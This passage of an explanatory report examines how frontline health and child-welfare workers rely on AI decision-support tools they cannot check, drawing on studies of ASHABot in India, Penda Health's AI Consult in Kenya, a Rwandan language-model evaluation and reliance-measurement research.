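# How frontline workers rely on AI advice they cannot check

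## Who are these workers, and why can they not check the advice?

Frontline workers are the people in health care and public services who deal directly with patients, clients or citizens, often after short training and with little supervision. They include village health workers, clinic staff below the rank of doctor, and social workers who handle reports of child abuse. Health services and public agencies increasingly give them decision-support software, which offers advice on a case but leaves the formal decision to a person. This arrangement relies on the person to catch the software's mistakes. Many frontline workers cannot do so, because they have no practical way to check a particular piece of advice before acting on it.

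### Three workers

India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports that they are women from the villages they serve and that each looks after about 1,000 people. They track pregnancies and vaccinations, hand out contraceptives and some medicines, and advise families on newborn care. The selection rules in *The impact of India's accredited social health activist (ASHA) program* call for schooling to class eight, and ASHAs receive 23 days of training over a year. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, 2025) still classes them as "community health volunteers" who earn incentives by the task.

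Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes one of these workers, Mani Devi, who saw a newborn in rural Rajasthan who was not gaining weight. She knew something was wrong, but not how serious it was or what to advise, so she typed a question in Hindi into ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot. It replied within seconds that a baby of that age should weigh around 4 to 5 kilograms. Devi could weigh the baby if she had a scale, but she could not tell whether 4 to 5 kilograms was the right standard, because she had asked the chatbot for lack of that knowledge.

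Primary care patients in Kenya often see a clinical officer, who holds a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and has done a year's supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinical officers fill this gap. In the Nairobi-area clinics where Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes. A clinical officer knows far more medicine than an ASHA and could spot many errors that an ASHA could not, but tends to lack a laboratory result or a senior colleague to ask.

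The third worker is a social worker in an American child protection office. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to go through new reports of abuse or neglect. They read what the caller alleged, look up the family's history, and decide whether to send an investigator. Some of them also see a number from 1 to 20 that represents the risk that the authorities will take the child into foster care within two years. The workers are experienced and have a good deal of information about the family, but they cannot know from it what will happen over the next two years.

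### The tools they meet

The oldest kind of tool is the fixed decision tree, a set of questions whose answers lead to advice that someone wrote beforehand. Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic chain, built such trees into its electronic patient record in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda ran other quality programmes at the same time. The trees covered only some common conditions, and Penda has since moved to a language model that reviews clinicians' notes. Trees have one advantage for workers, who can follow the branches and check each step against the printed guideline.

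Risk scores give workers no such way to check them. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) uses their traditional name, actuarial risk assessment, for tools that rely on statistical associations between an outcome and a set of risk factors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania holds hundreds of data fields on the children and adults in a report, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that call workers could not use so much data systematically, so the county introduced a tool that reduces it to one number. A single case also cannot show that such a number is wrong. Suppose that a quarter of the children with a score of 17 enter foster care within two years. A child with that score who stays at home fits the prediction just as well as one who enters care. Testing the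 score takes hundreds of cases, and a case worker sees them one at a time.

Image readers turn a photograph, a video or a sound into a measurement or a diagnosis. In one Indian programme, ASHAs film newborns with a phone, and an app called Shishu Maapan estimates the baby's weight and length. In Wadhwani AI's *Simplifying newborn anthropometry one smartphone video at a time*, a worker welcomes the change because she no longer has to carry scales up several floors in the heat. But the scales were the only instrument she could have used to check the app's estimate. Health workers with no diagnostic background also learn to use a stethoscope with built-in AI, according to NITI Aayog's *How AI Diagnostics Are Reaching India's Frontline Health Workers*.

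Language models, the newest of these tools, take questions and return answers in ordinary words on almost any subject. ASHABot searches a library that doctors have curated and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to compose a reply from what it retrieves. In a pilot with 374 questions, reviewers from the partner charity marked 290 replies accurate (17 of them incomplete) and 9 inaccurate; the other 75 were messages that the bot had no answer. The error rate among the answers given was low, about 3%, but the nine wrong answers were hard for the user to spot because they were in the same fluent Hindi as the rest.

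### What stands in the way of checking

Several obstacles keep workers from checking AI advice, and they call for different remedies. Developers can most easily improve the screen, but a better screen would not remove some of the obstacles.

The most obvious reason workers cannot check the advice is that they lack the knowledge. Someone with three weeks' training cannot judge a dose by looking at it. A screen can help a little by showing the relevant guideline passage beside the advice, so the worker can compare the two. But the worker may still misread what is on the screen. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which ASHAs widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI diagnosis. The guideline itself may also be faulty. Three of ASHABot's nine wrong answers in the pilot came from discrepancies in government-approved documents,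 for example over dosage.

Some workers also cannot check the advice because the patient has not been tested. In the control group of the Kenyan trial, clinical officers classed 1,578 patients as at risk of diabetes, and 92 of them (5.8%) had a diabetes test. Cost, stock shortages and patients' reluctance could each explain some of the missing tests. An officer who receives the suggestion "possible diabetes" will usually have no blood sugar reading when deciding whether to act on it. Even if software prompts the officer to test, the clinic still needs a kit and someone has to pay for it.

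Lack of time is the obstacle that design can do most to ease. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) describes a rural nurse who may treat more than 70 patients a day, which leaves under seven minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. Child welfare teams in a Colorado county settled most reports after one to two minutes of discussion, according to *Sibyl* (2021). That is too short to read a page of reasons, but a display that puts the decisive fact first can make a quick check possible. Grimon and Mills found signs of this in the teams' discussion notes. The score seems to have saved workers some searching through old records and left them more attention for the current allegation.

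Many workers also have nobody to ask. An ASHA's supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife, who has 18 months of training and covers several villages. She is hard to reach and does not always know the answer, and ASHAs hesitate to raise subjects such as sexual health with her. In parts of Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria, a community health worker may be the only source of care or health information within reach (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025, *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers*). ASHABot forwards questions it cannot answer to several nurse-midwives. This works only as long as they have time, and the nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their answers.

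The last obstacle is that workers rarely find out what happened after their decisions, so they never learn which kinds of advice to doubt. A patient who does not return to the clinic may have recovered, gone elsewhere or died. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, about 70% of reports led to no investigation, and many of those families never heard that anyone had reported them. Even a known outcome can mislead, because the decision to investigate can change the outcome that the score predicts. If a high-scoring family gets a visit and the child stays safe, the score may have been too high or the visit may have worked. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) focuses on this problem. Redesigning the display cannot show which explanation is right, so someone has to follow up the cases and link the records, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital data.

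### Words for what workers do

The terms used to describe this reliance predate language models and come from research on cockpits, control rooms and factories. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), separated misuse, which is relying on automation more than it merits, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They used abuse to mean managers and designers automating a task without thinking about the people left to run it. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not fully determine. A worker may distrust a tool and still follow its advice because a supervisor reads the log, or trust it and ignore it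 on a busy day.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | What the worker feels about the tool | An ASHA believes that the chatbot is usually right |
| Reliance | What the worker does with advice: follow, change or ignore it | She gives a mother the dose in the chatbot's reply |
| Automation bias | Following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it | A clinical officer prescribes a drug that the software wrongly suggested; another sends home a very sick child because no alert appeared |
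| Blanket rejection | Ignoring a tool's advice whether or not it is right | An officer closes every alert unread |
| Override | A recorded decision that goes against the tool's advice | A call worker closes a report although its score falls in the band where county guidelines urge an investigation |
| Gaming | Changing what goes into the tool or the record to get a wanted answer or meet a target | A health worker enters a fever as 38.4°C because 38.5°C would trigger a referral |
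| Escalation | Passing a case to a better qualified person instead of deciding it alone | An ASHA sends an underweight newborn to hospital |

Automation bias includes both following wrong advice and missing a problem that the system failed to flag. The second error is harder for a worker to notice because there is nothing on the screen to doubt, and a worker who has come to depend on alerts may stop looking for problems.

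Much of the literature on these failures is written with doctors in mind. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes good practice as forming a view before consulting the system, treating its output as one piece of evidence, and verifying any disagreement. That is sound advice for a doctor with a laboratory nearby, but Mani Devi could have managed the first two steps at most. The usual account of overreliance has the same problem. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes overreliance as deferring to the algorithm and discounting one's own expertise, but an ASHA, though expert on the households she visits, has very little expertise about drug doses to discount.

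### Why the advice is worth having

Workers who cannot check a tool could ignore it, but a study from Rwanda suggests that they would miss much good advice. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. The workers sent in 7,143 questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or missing information a clinician would need, which left 5,609. More than a thousand concerned malaria. One asked how to help a woman who had begun speaking loudly during a discussion held to commemorate the 1994 genocide.

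Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered the workers' questions as an expert advice line might, if Rwanda had one. Five language models answered the same questions. For a random sample of 506 questions, senior doctors graded every reply from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions.

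All five models scored higher than the clinicians. In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, and the weakest model, Meditron-70B, 3.99. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by at least 0.38 on every criterion. The clinicians did worst on family planning (3.42 for general practitioners, 3.24 for nurses), which is a large part of a community health worker's job. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable, and the other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still beat the clinicians. An answer cost $5.43 from a general practitioner and $3.80 from a nurse. An answer from a model cost about a third of a cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda, because the models break Kinyarwanda text into more pieces and providers charge by the piece.

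Some of the models' lead probably reflects how the study was set up. The graders seemed to favour long, structured replies over the clinicians' short ones. The questions were also tidier than those a worker would type between house visits, because the workers had a day's training in composing them, nurses discarded one in five, and linguists corrected the transcripts. On the other hand, stronger models have since replaced all five, and the clinicians in the study are better advisers than most community health workers can reach. A more serious limit is that an average score of 4.5 does not help a worker tell which replies are bad.

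Good answers do not automatically lead to good decisions. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, compared with 76% for doctors who could consult it and 74% for doctors without it. Results were better for the child protection score. In Grimon and Mills's randomized trial, hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score, and the teams did not follow it mechanically.

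Funders are already investing in such tools. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) lists Horizon 1000, a $50 million health initiative with OpenAI, among the Gates Foundation's major projects in the country. Having experts check the answers would be the obvious safeguard. Rutunda and colleagues paid their graders $9.17 per assessment. They calculated that even at a tenth of that rate, checking the answer to one question each working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

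## What is the right amount of deference when advice cannot be checked?

If experts cannot review every answer, a frontline worker has to decide what to do without knowing whether the advice is right. She can follow it, use her own judgement, or escalate the case to someone better qualified. These options differ in how often they lead to the right decision in cases of this kind, and in the time, effort and inconvenience they involve. Following the advice takes almost no effort, using her own judgement takes a little time and thought, and escalating takes up a supervisor's time and may require the patient to wait or travel.

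Comparing the options means adding the burden of using each one to the harm its mistakes are likely to do. If a tool is right in 80% of cases and a supervisor in 90%, escalating ten cases prevents one mistake on average. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when the harm from one mistake outweighs the burden of ten escalations, as it easily does for an overdose given to a newborn but not for a poorly worded leaflet. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) lists stakes, reversibility, the resources needed for verification and access to outside experts as factors that may determine whether to rely on a model or ask for human review, but leaves open how to weigh them.

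According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with an AI's correct recommendations and disagreeing with its incorrect ones. A worker who cannot check the advice could meet that standard only by luck. An alternative is to judge her strategy instead of the outcome, so that deferring is right when the AI is likely to perform better than she would. She can meet this standard without knowing whether a particular piece of advice is right. For example, a health worker who follows a tool with a good record has chosen sensibly even if it gives her one of its rare bad answers.

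Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain that deciding case by case whether to follow a tool's advice helps only if something distinguishes the good advice from the bad. Some errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, while others are random. If all of a tool's errors are random, people should always rely on it when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse.

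### What following advice gains and loses

Advice can improve or spoil a decision only when the worker would otherwise have decided differently. In some of those cases the advice would correct her, and in others it would mislead her. The net benefit of the tool, compared with the worker deciding alone, is therefore:

> Net benefit = (share of advice that would correct the worker × rate at which she follows it) − (share of advice that would mislead her × rate at which she follows it)

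An experiment with doctors gives real numbers for this formula. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Alone, they were right in 70.8% of 736 decisions. In 171 decisions (23.2%), the doctor was wrong and the model was right, and the doctors switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. In 48 decisions (6.5%), the doctor was right and the model was wrong, and the doctors abandoned the right answer 35.4% of the time. The first kind of switch added 14.9 percentage points to accuracy and the second removed 2.3, for a net benefit of 12.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 11.8 points because in six other decisions a doctor dropped a right answer that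 matched the model's.

These doctors could partly tell good advice from bad, since they followed the right advice nearly twice as often as the wrong. Yet they would have done better by following all of it, because the model was right in 87.5% of the decisions and the doctors using it were right in 82.6%. They rejected 31 pieces of misleading advice, but also 61 that would have corrected them. A community health worker would have had even less basis for judging the advice.

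### One hundred cases

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a worker, on her own, is right in 60. Suppose also their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong than when it is right. Both are then right in 48 cases, only the model in 32, only the worker in 12, and neither in 8. If she always follows the model, she gains 32 right decisions and loses 12, which takes her from 60 to 80.

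Now suppose she follows a random half of the advice. She gets 40 of the 50 followed cases right and 30 of the other 50, for a total of 70. If f is the share of advice she follows, her score out of 100 is 80f + 60(1 − f). This is a straight line from 60, where she never follows the advice, to 80, where she always does. A sloping straight line is highest at one end, so following part of the advice at random is never the best policy. A worker who rejects every fifth answer just to stay sceptical makes four fewer right decisions in every 100.

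Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for decisions with two options, where overriding the AI means choosing the opposite answer. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows 70% of the recommendations of an AI that is 70% accurate will be right only 58% of the time. Whatever share she follows, her expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's.

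A worker who sometimes rejects the advice will do better than one who always follows it only if she rejects wrong advice at a much higher rate than right advice. In the example, the model would correct her in 32 cases and mislead her in 12, so her rejection rate for wrong advice must be more than about 2.7 times (32 ÷ 12) her rejection rate for right advice. The doctors needed a ratio of about 3.6, but theirs was 1.8.

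A warning from the model might help her do this. Suppose the model marks its advice as uncertain in 30 of the 100 cases and is right in 17 of those. It is then right in 63 of the other 70. Suppose too that a supervisor is right nine times in ten.

| What the worker does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 60 |
| Follows half of the advice at random | 70 |
| Always follows | 80 |
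| Follows the 70 confident answers and uses her own judgement on the 30 unsure cases | 81 |
| Does the same, but sends 10 of the 30 to the supervisor | 84 |
| Follows the 70 confident answers and sends all 30 unsure cases to the supervisor | 90 |
| Sends all 100 cases to the supervisor | 90 |

If the worker has only her own judgement to fall back on, the warning gains her one right decision, because she gets 18 of the 30 unsure cases right and the model gets 17. That gain depends on her being as accurate on the unsure cases as on the rest, but cases that confuse a model are often hard for people too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on detecting empathy in which models disagreed on the same examples that left human annotators unsure. If the worker's accuracy drops to 50% on the unsure cases, she gets 15 of them right and her total falls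 to 78, which is lower than if she had ignored the warning and followed the model.

So a warning helps little without a better option to turn to, but it helps a lot when there is a supervisor. Sending the supervisor only the 30 unsure cases produces as many right decisions as sending all 100, so the warning saves 70 consultations. At the $3.80 that a nurse's answer cost in Rwanda, 30 consultations would cost $114. They would yield nine more right decisions than the worker's own judgement, at less than $13 each. If the supervisor has time for only ten of the unsure cases, the total is 84 right decisions.

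An audit can serve the same purpose as a warning. Suppose records show that the model is right in 72 of 80 common cases but only 8 of 20 cases of a rarer kind. A worker who follows the model on the common cases and uses her own judgement on the rest gets 84 of the 100 right, if she is still right on 60% of the rare ones. She does not have to judge whether any single answer is correct, but someone has to tell her which kinds of case to treat differently.

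### How studies measure reliance

The two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed correspond to the two halves of the net-benefit formula. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases in which the advice confirms her first answer, because nobody can then tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself. For the doctors in the dermatology experiment, relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

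Discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance is enough to measure it alone, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw only the AI's verdict, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%. Together, these figures mean that participants followed about 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they had almost no discrimination. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the tool advised. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, the gap was about 8 points.

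*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the ratio of the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice, rather than the difference. The drawback is that a ratio doesn't show how much advice people use. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has the same ratio as someone who follows 80% and 40%, though the first person gets almost nothing from the tool.

Many studies report simpler figures that measure none of these things. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI. In the 100-case example, if each case has only two possible answers, a worker who never looks at the model still agrees with it in 56 cases, the 48 where both are right and the 8 where both are wrong. Eight of the experiments reported how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing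 with it. That figure excludes chance agreement but still counts good and bad switches together.

Final accuracy, which 16 of the experiments used, has a different weakness because it rises whenever people rely more on a tool that is better than they are. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw its separate verdicts on the photos and the specifications. The extra detail made participants more likely to follow the AI both when it was right (from 69.8% to 74.7%) and when it was wrong (from 58.1% to 64.2%). Accuracy rose by one to three points, just short of statistical significance, but discrimination between right and wrong advice did not improve.

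A trust survey is even less useful here because it measures trust in the tool as a whole, so it cannot show whether people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones. It also does not predict very well how much advice people follow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire on trust and willingness to rely on the AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with its advice.

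In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how far people fall short of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it optimally. They separate reliance loss, which comes from following too much or too little advice overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following about the right amount in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that participants had followed the AI too often, but that this led to only a small loss compared with the loss from poor discrimination. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering the participants' opinions.

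If a worker cannot tell good answers from bad, even an ideal decision-maker in her position could do no better than follow all the advice. The ten right decisions she loses by tossing a coin are therefore all reliance loss. Training her to spot errors would not recover those decisions if the errors show no signs she could detect, but telling her how accurate the model is compared with people in her job might.

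These measures are hard to use outside the laboratory because they require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and someone has to know the right answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made one decision before seeing the advice and another after. Clinics seldom record a first opinion. An ASHA who asks a chatbot because she has no idea what to do does not have one, so the useful comparison is with what she would have done without the chatbot. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so their figures are a poor guide to how health workers behave.

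### The case for following almost everything

By this arithmetic, a worker does best by deferring almost always to a model that is much better than they are. In the next table, the worker still makes 60 right decisions out of 100 and the errors are still independent, but the model gets better.

| Cases the model gets right | Cases where it would correct her | Cases where it would mislead her | How many times as often she must reject wrong advice as right advice to beat always following |
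|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 95 | 38 | 3 | 13 |
| 99 | 39.6 | 0.6 | 66 |

A worker with a moderately good sense of when to doubt the advice would improve on the 80% model, but almost nobody would improve on the 99% model. Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two-option decisions by counting overrides. An AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases makes only ten mistakes, so a person who overrides it 20 times spoils at least as many right answers as she corrects wrong ones. To do better than the AI alone, she must follow more than 80% of its advice. If the AI is right in 70 cases, she must follow more than 40%.

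Following this reasoning, *In Search of Verifiability* raises the question of whether people should let an AI operate alone if it performs at a superhuman level. In a village, a frontline worker would still have to examine the child and give the medicine. But she would be carrying out the AI's decisions, and the formal right to overrule it would be of little use to her.

One objection is that the worker often knows things that the model does not. A health worker may see that a child is too drowsy to drink but not have typed it in. Suppose that 5 of the 20 mistakes the 80% model makes in 100 cases come from missing facts like this. If the worker overrides the model in those 5 cases and follows it in the rest, she gets 85 right, even though she cannot check its other answers. This is a good reason to override the model, but only when she can name a fact it lacked. A vague feeling that the answer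 is wrong is not enough. She can often give a language model the missing fact and ask again, but she usually cannot add one to a risk score calculated from county records.

Another objection is that accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that sending home a child with severe pneumonia does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Referral is then the better choice whenever the chance of severe pneumonia is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If a tool advises treatment at home and 5% of the children who get that advice are severely ill, the worker should still refer the child. If the figure is 1%, she should follow the tool. She can therefore follow any advice to refer, but she needs a more reliable tool before she follows advice to treat at home. At 5%, however, nineteen of every twenty families she refers against the tool's advice would make the trip unnecessarily,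 and a small hospital might not cope with the extra patients.

The objection about scale is harder to put into a formula. Health workers who rely on their own judgment make different mistakes from one another. If they all follow one model that has the wrong dose for a drug, every patient who needs that drug gets the wrong dose. There may be fewer mistakes in total, but they fall on the same patients, and a colleague who relies on the same app is unlikely to catch them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that weaknesses shared by institutions that buy the same system can amplify failures. People also find agreement persuasive even when it is not a sign of accuracy. In the used-car experiment, both of the AI's separate verdicts came from the same model, and it was no more accurate when they agreed. Yet participants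 who could see that the verdicts agreed rejected only 25% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict.

The risk of one error affecting many patients is a reason for whoever runs the tool to test it thoroughly and watch for patterns in the results, which individual workers cannot do. It does not follow that each worker should defer less. If the model recommends a wrong dose and one in ten workers rejects its advice at random, nine in ten of the affected patients still get that dose, while other patients miss out on good advice. A shared error is also easier to fix, because one correction reaches everyone.

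Better models also change which cases are worth escalating. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 cases, marks ten as unsure, and gets six of those ten right. Sending the ten to a supervisor who is right nine times in ten raises the total to 98. Sending all 100 would lower it to 90, because the model is now better than the supervisor on the other 90 cases. A supervisor could still improve on the model's confident answers by doing something the model cannot, such as examining the patient or ordering a test.

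Ibrahim and colleagues argue that long dependence on AI can also erode people's ability to manage without it. They think this matters less when the skill is narrow and the tool very reliable, as with mental arithmetic and calculators. Diagnosis is a much broader skill, and a worker can lose access to the tool when her phone has no signal. If she is right 60% of the time alone, she will make 35 fewer right decisions per 100 cases than she would by following a model that is right 95% of the time. If years of following the model have lowered her own accuracy to 50%, she will make 45 fewer.

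## How do clinic staff respond to a language model that reviews their work?

Researchers have studied in unusual detail what clinic staff do with such advice at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain that moved from decision trees to a language model. Clinical officers see most of the patients at its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes they type into the electronic patient record and points out possible mistakes. Researchers reviewed a sample of the tool's advice from 2024, compared officers with and without it in early 2025, and then ran a randomised trial.

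### From a button to a traffic light

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. It ran only when an officer clicked a button and chose a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. From September, officers could also ask for a rating of their notes. The software sent the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed the reply in a text box.

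*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports how often officers used the language model that reviewed their work. The share of visits in which they used it rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. By September 2024, that share ranged from 41% at one clinic to 81% at another. Officers liked short answers, and 61% of their requests were for the summary.

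An officer who doesn't know she has made a mistake has no reason to click for advice, so Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background without being asked, and launched the second version in January 2025. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends the record to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue, although she can close it and change nothing.

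*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American public radio network NPR, describes a yellow alert that worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose had a cold. The alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could check the advice herself instead of relying on the model, because the alert specified what to examine and she had the stethoscope and the training to do it.

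Korom and colleagues report that Penda needed many attempts to make alerts arrive at a useful moment. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. In another test version, closing a red pop-up set off a new check of the note the officer was still writing, which could produce another red pop-up. When many officers began using the tool at once, replies slowed so much that they came too late to help, and engineers had to bring the average response time back below three seconds.

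Penda set the thresholds for each colour mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and giving it examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always had to trigger a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much more detailed notes than the clinics normally kept. Penda relaxed that threshold because officers who see too many alerts may start to ignore the serious ones. It added the green tick after officers in testing waited to see whether an alert was coming.

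### What officers did with advice they had asked for

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still had to click a button to consult the model. A panel of Kenyan doctors read the officer's first note, the model's reply and the final note. In every visit, the officer had asked for the full consultation. Officers chose this option in only 15% of requests, so the results may not hold for the short summaries they preferred.

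The doctors found a safety concern in 547 of the first notes (37%), most often an inappropriate medicine. In 137 notes, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, and only 3.4% of its replies contained made-up or inaccurate content. In one reply, the model misread "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

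Officers nonetheless changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%). They made minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. In one visit that led to a major change, an officer had assessed a child for a cough and stomach pain. The model flagged the child's long history of soiling and suggested constipation as the cause. The officer examined the child again and started treatment.

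The 62% figure overstates how much good advice went to waste, since many notes needed no correction. A better measure is the 362 visits in which an officer kept to a risky plan even though the reply contained helpful advice about it. In another 118 visits, the advice led the officer to remove a risk, either completely (67 visits) or partly (51).

The doctors judged 115 replies (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously so. Penda's audit of 100 early cases had found no unsafe replies, but a sample that small can easily miss an uncommon problem. Officers adopted this advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it appeared in 67 final records. One patient got an antibiotic inappropriately as a result. Penda's quality team checked the patients' outcomes and found that none had come to harm.

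Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice (58% against 22%). The 58% is 67 of the 115 harmful replies. The 22% matches the 118 visits in which advice reduced a risk, divided by the 547 in which the first note raised a safety concern. Counting only the visits in which officers either used helpful advice about a risk (118) or ignored it (362) gives 25%. In the paper's abstract, a figure of 12.1% is given for the 118 visits, but it is actually the share of the 552 visits with a changed note in which the risk disappeared completely (67 visits). The number of harmful recommendations in the final records is also 67, by coincidence.

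The 58% and 22% figures do not measure the same behaviour. Helpful advice counted as followed only if the officer changed her note, whereas harmful advice could count as followed even if she did nothing. An audit of the cases rated as major concerns found that most were omissions, for example when the model endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. If an officer never read such a reply and left the treatment in place, a reviewer could conclude that she had followed harmful advice. Some of the gap between the figures therefore probably comes from officers leaving their notes unchanged regardless of the reply. The model's approval may still have done harm in these cases, because it gives an officer less reason to reconsider a bad plan.

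### Why they passed over good advice

Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, about the first version. The staff explained why officers did not ask for advice or did not use it. The interviews took place before red alerts were introduced, so they don't cover why officers might ignore them.

Confidence was a common reason for not consulting the tool. If a case looked familiar once the officer had the basic facts, she might not use the tool at all. Six of those interviewed kept it for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it only occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Relying on confidence works only if officers are usually right when they feel confident. In the record review, the doctors found safety concerns in 36 of the 250 first notes they rated as high quality, so even good notes sometimes contained mistakes worth catching.

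Some of the advice also did not fit local conditions. The model recommended medicines that Kenyan pharmacies do not stock and tests that small clinics do not do. Its advice on fluids for dehydration differed from the national protocol, and it misidentified Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic. Such mistakes were rare, but any officer could spot them. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that they damaged confidence in the tool and led officers to ignore good advice as well. If so, officers were judging the model by the errors they could see, which may be a poor guide to how well it diagnoses illness.

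Slow internet was another nuisance. Seven people recalled being sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. But dislike of the tool cannot have been the main problem, since officers rated 31% of the replies and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up.

### What changed when Penda coached its officers

Making the advice automatic did not at first make officers act on it. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to the 57 clinicians who had the tool with visits to the 49 who did not, 39,849 visits in all. The software still checked the work of the clinicians without the tool and stored the results without showing them, so Penda knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

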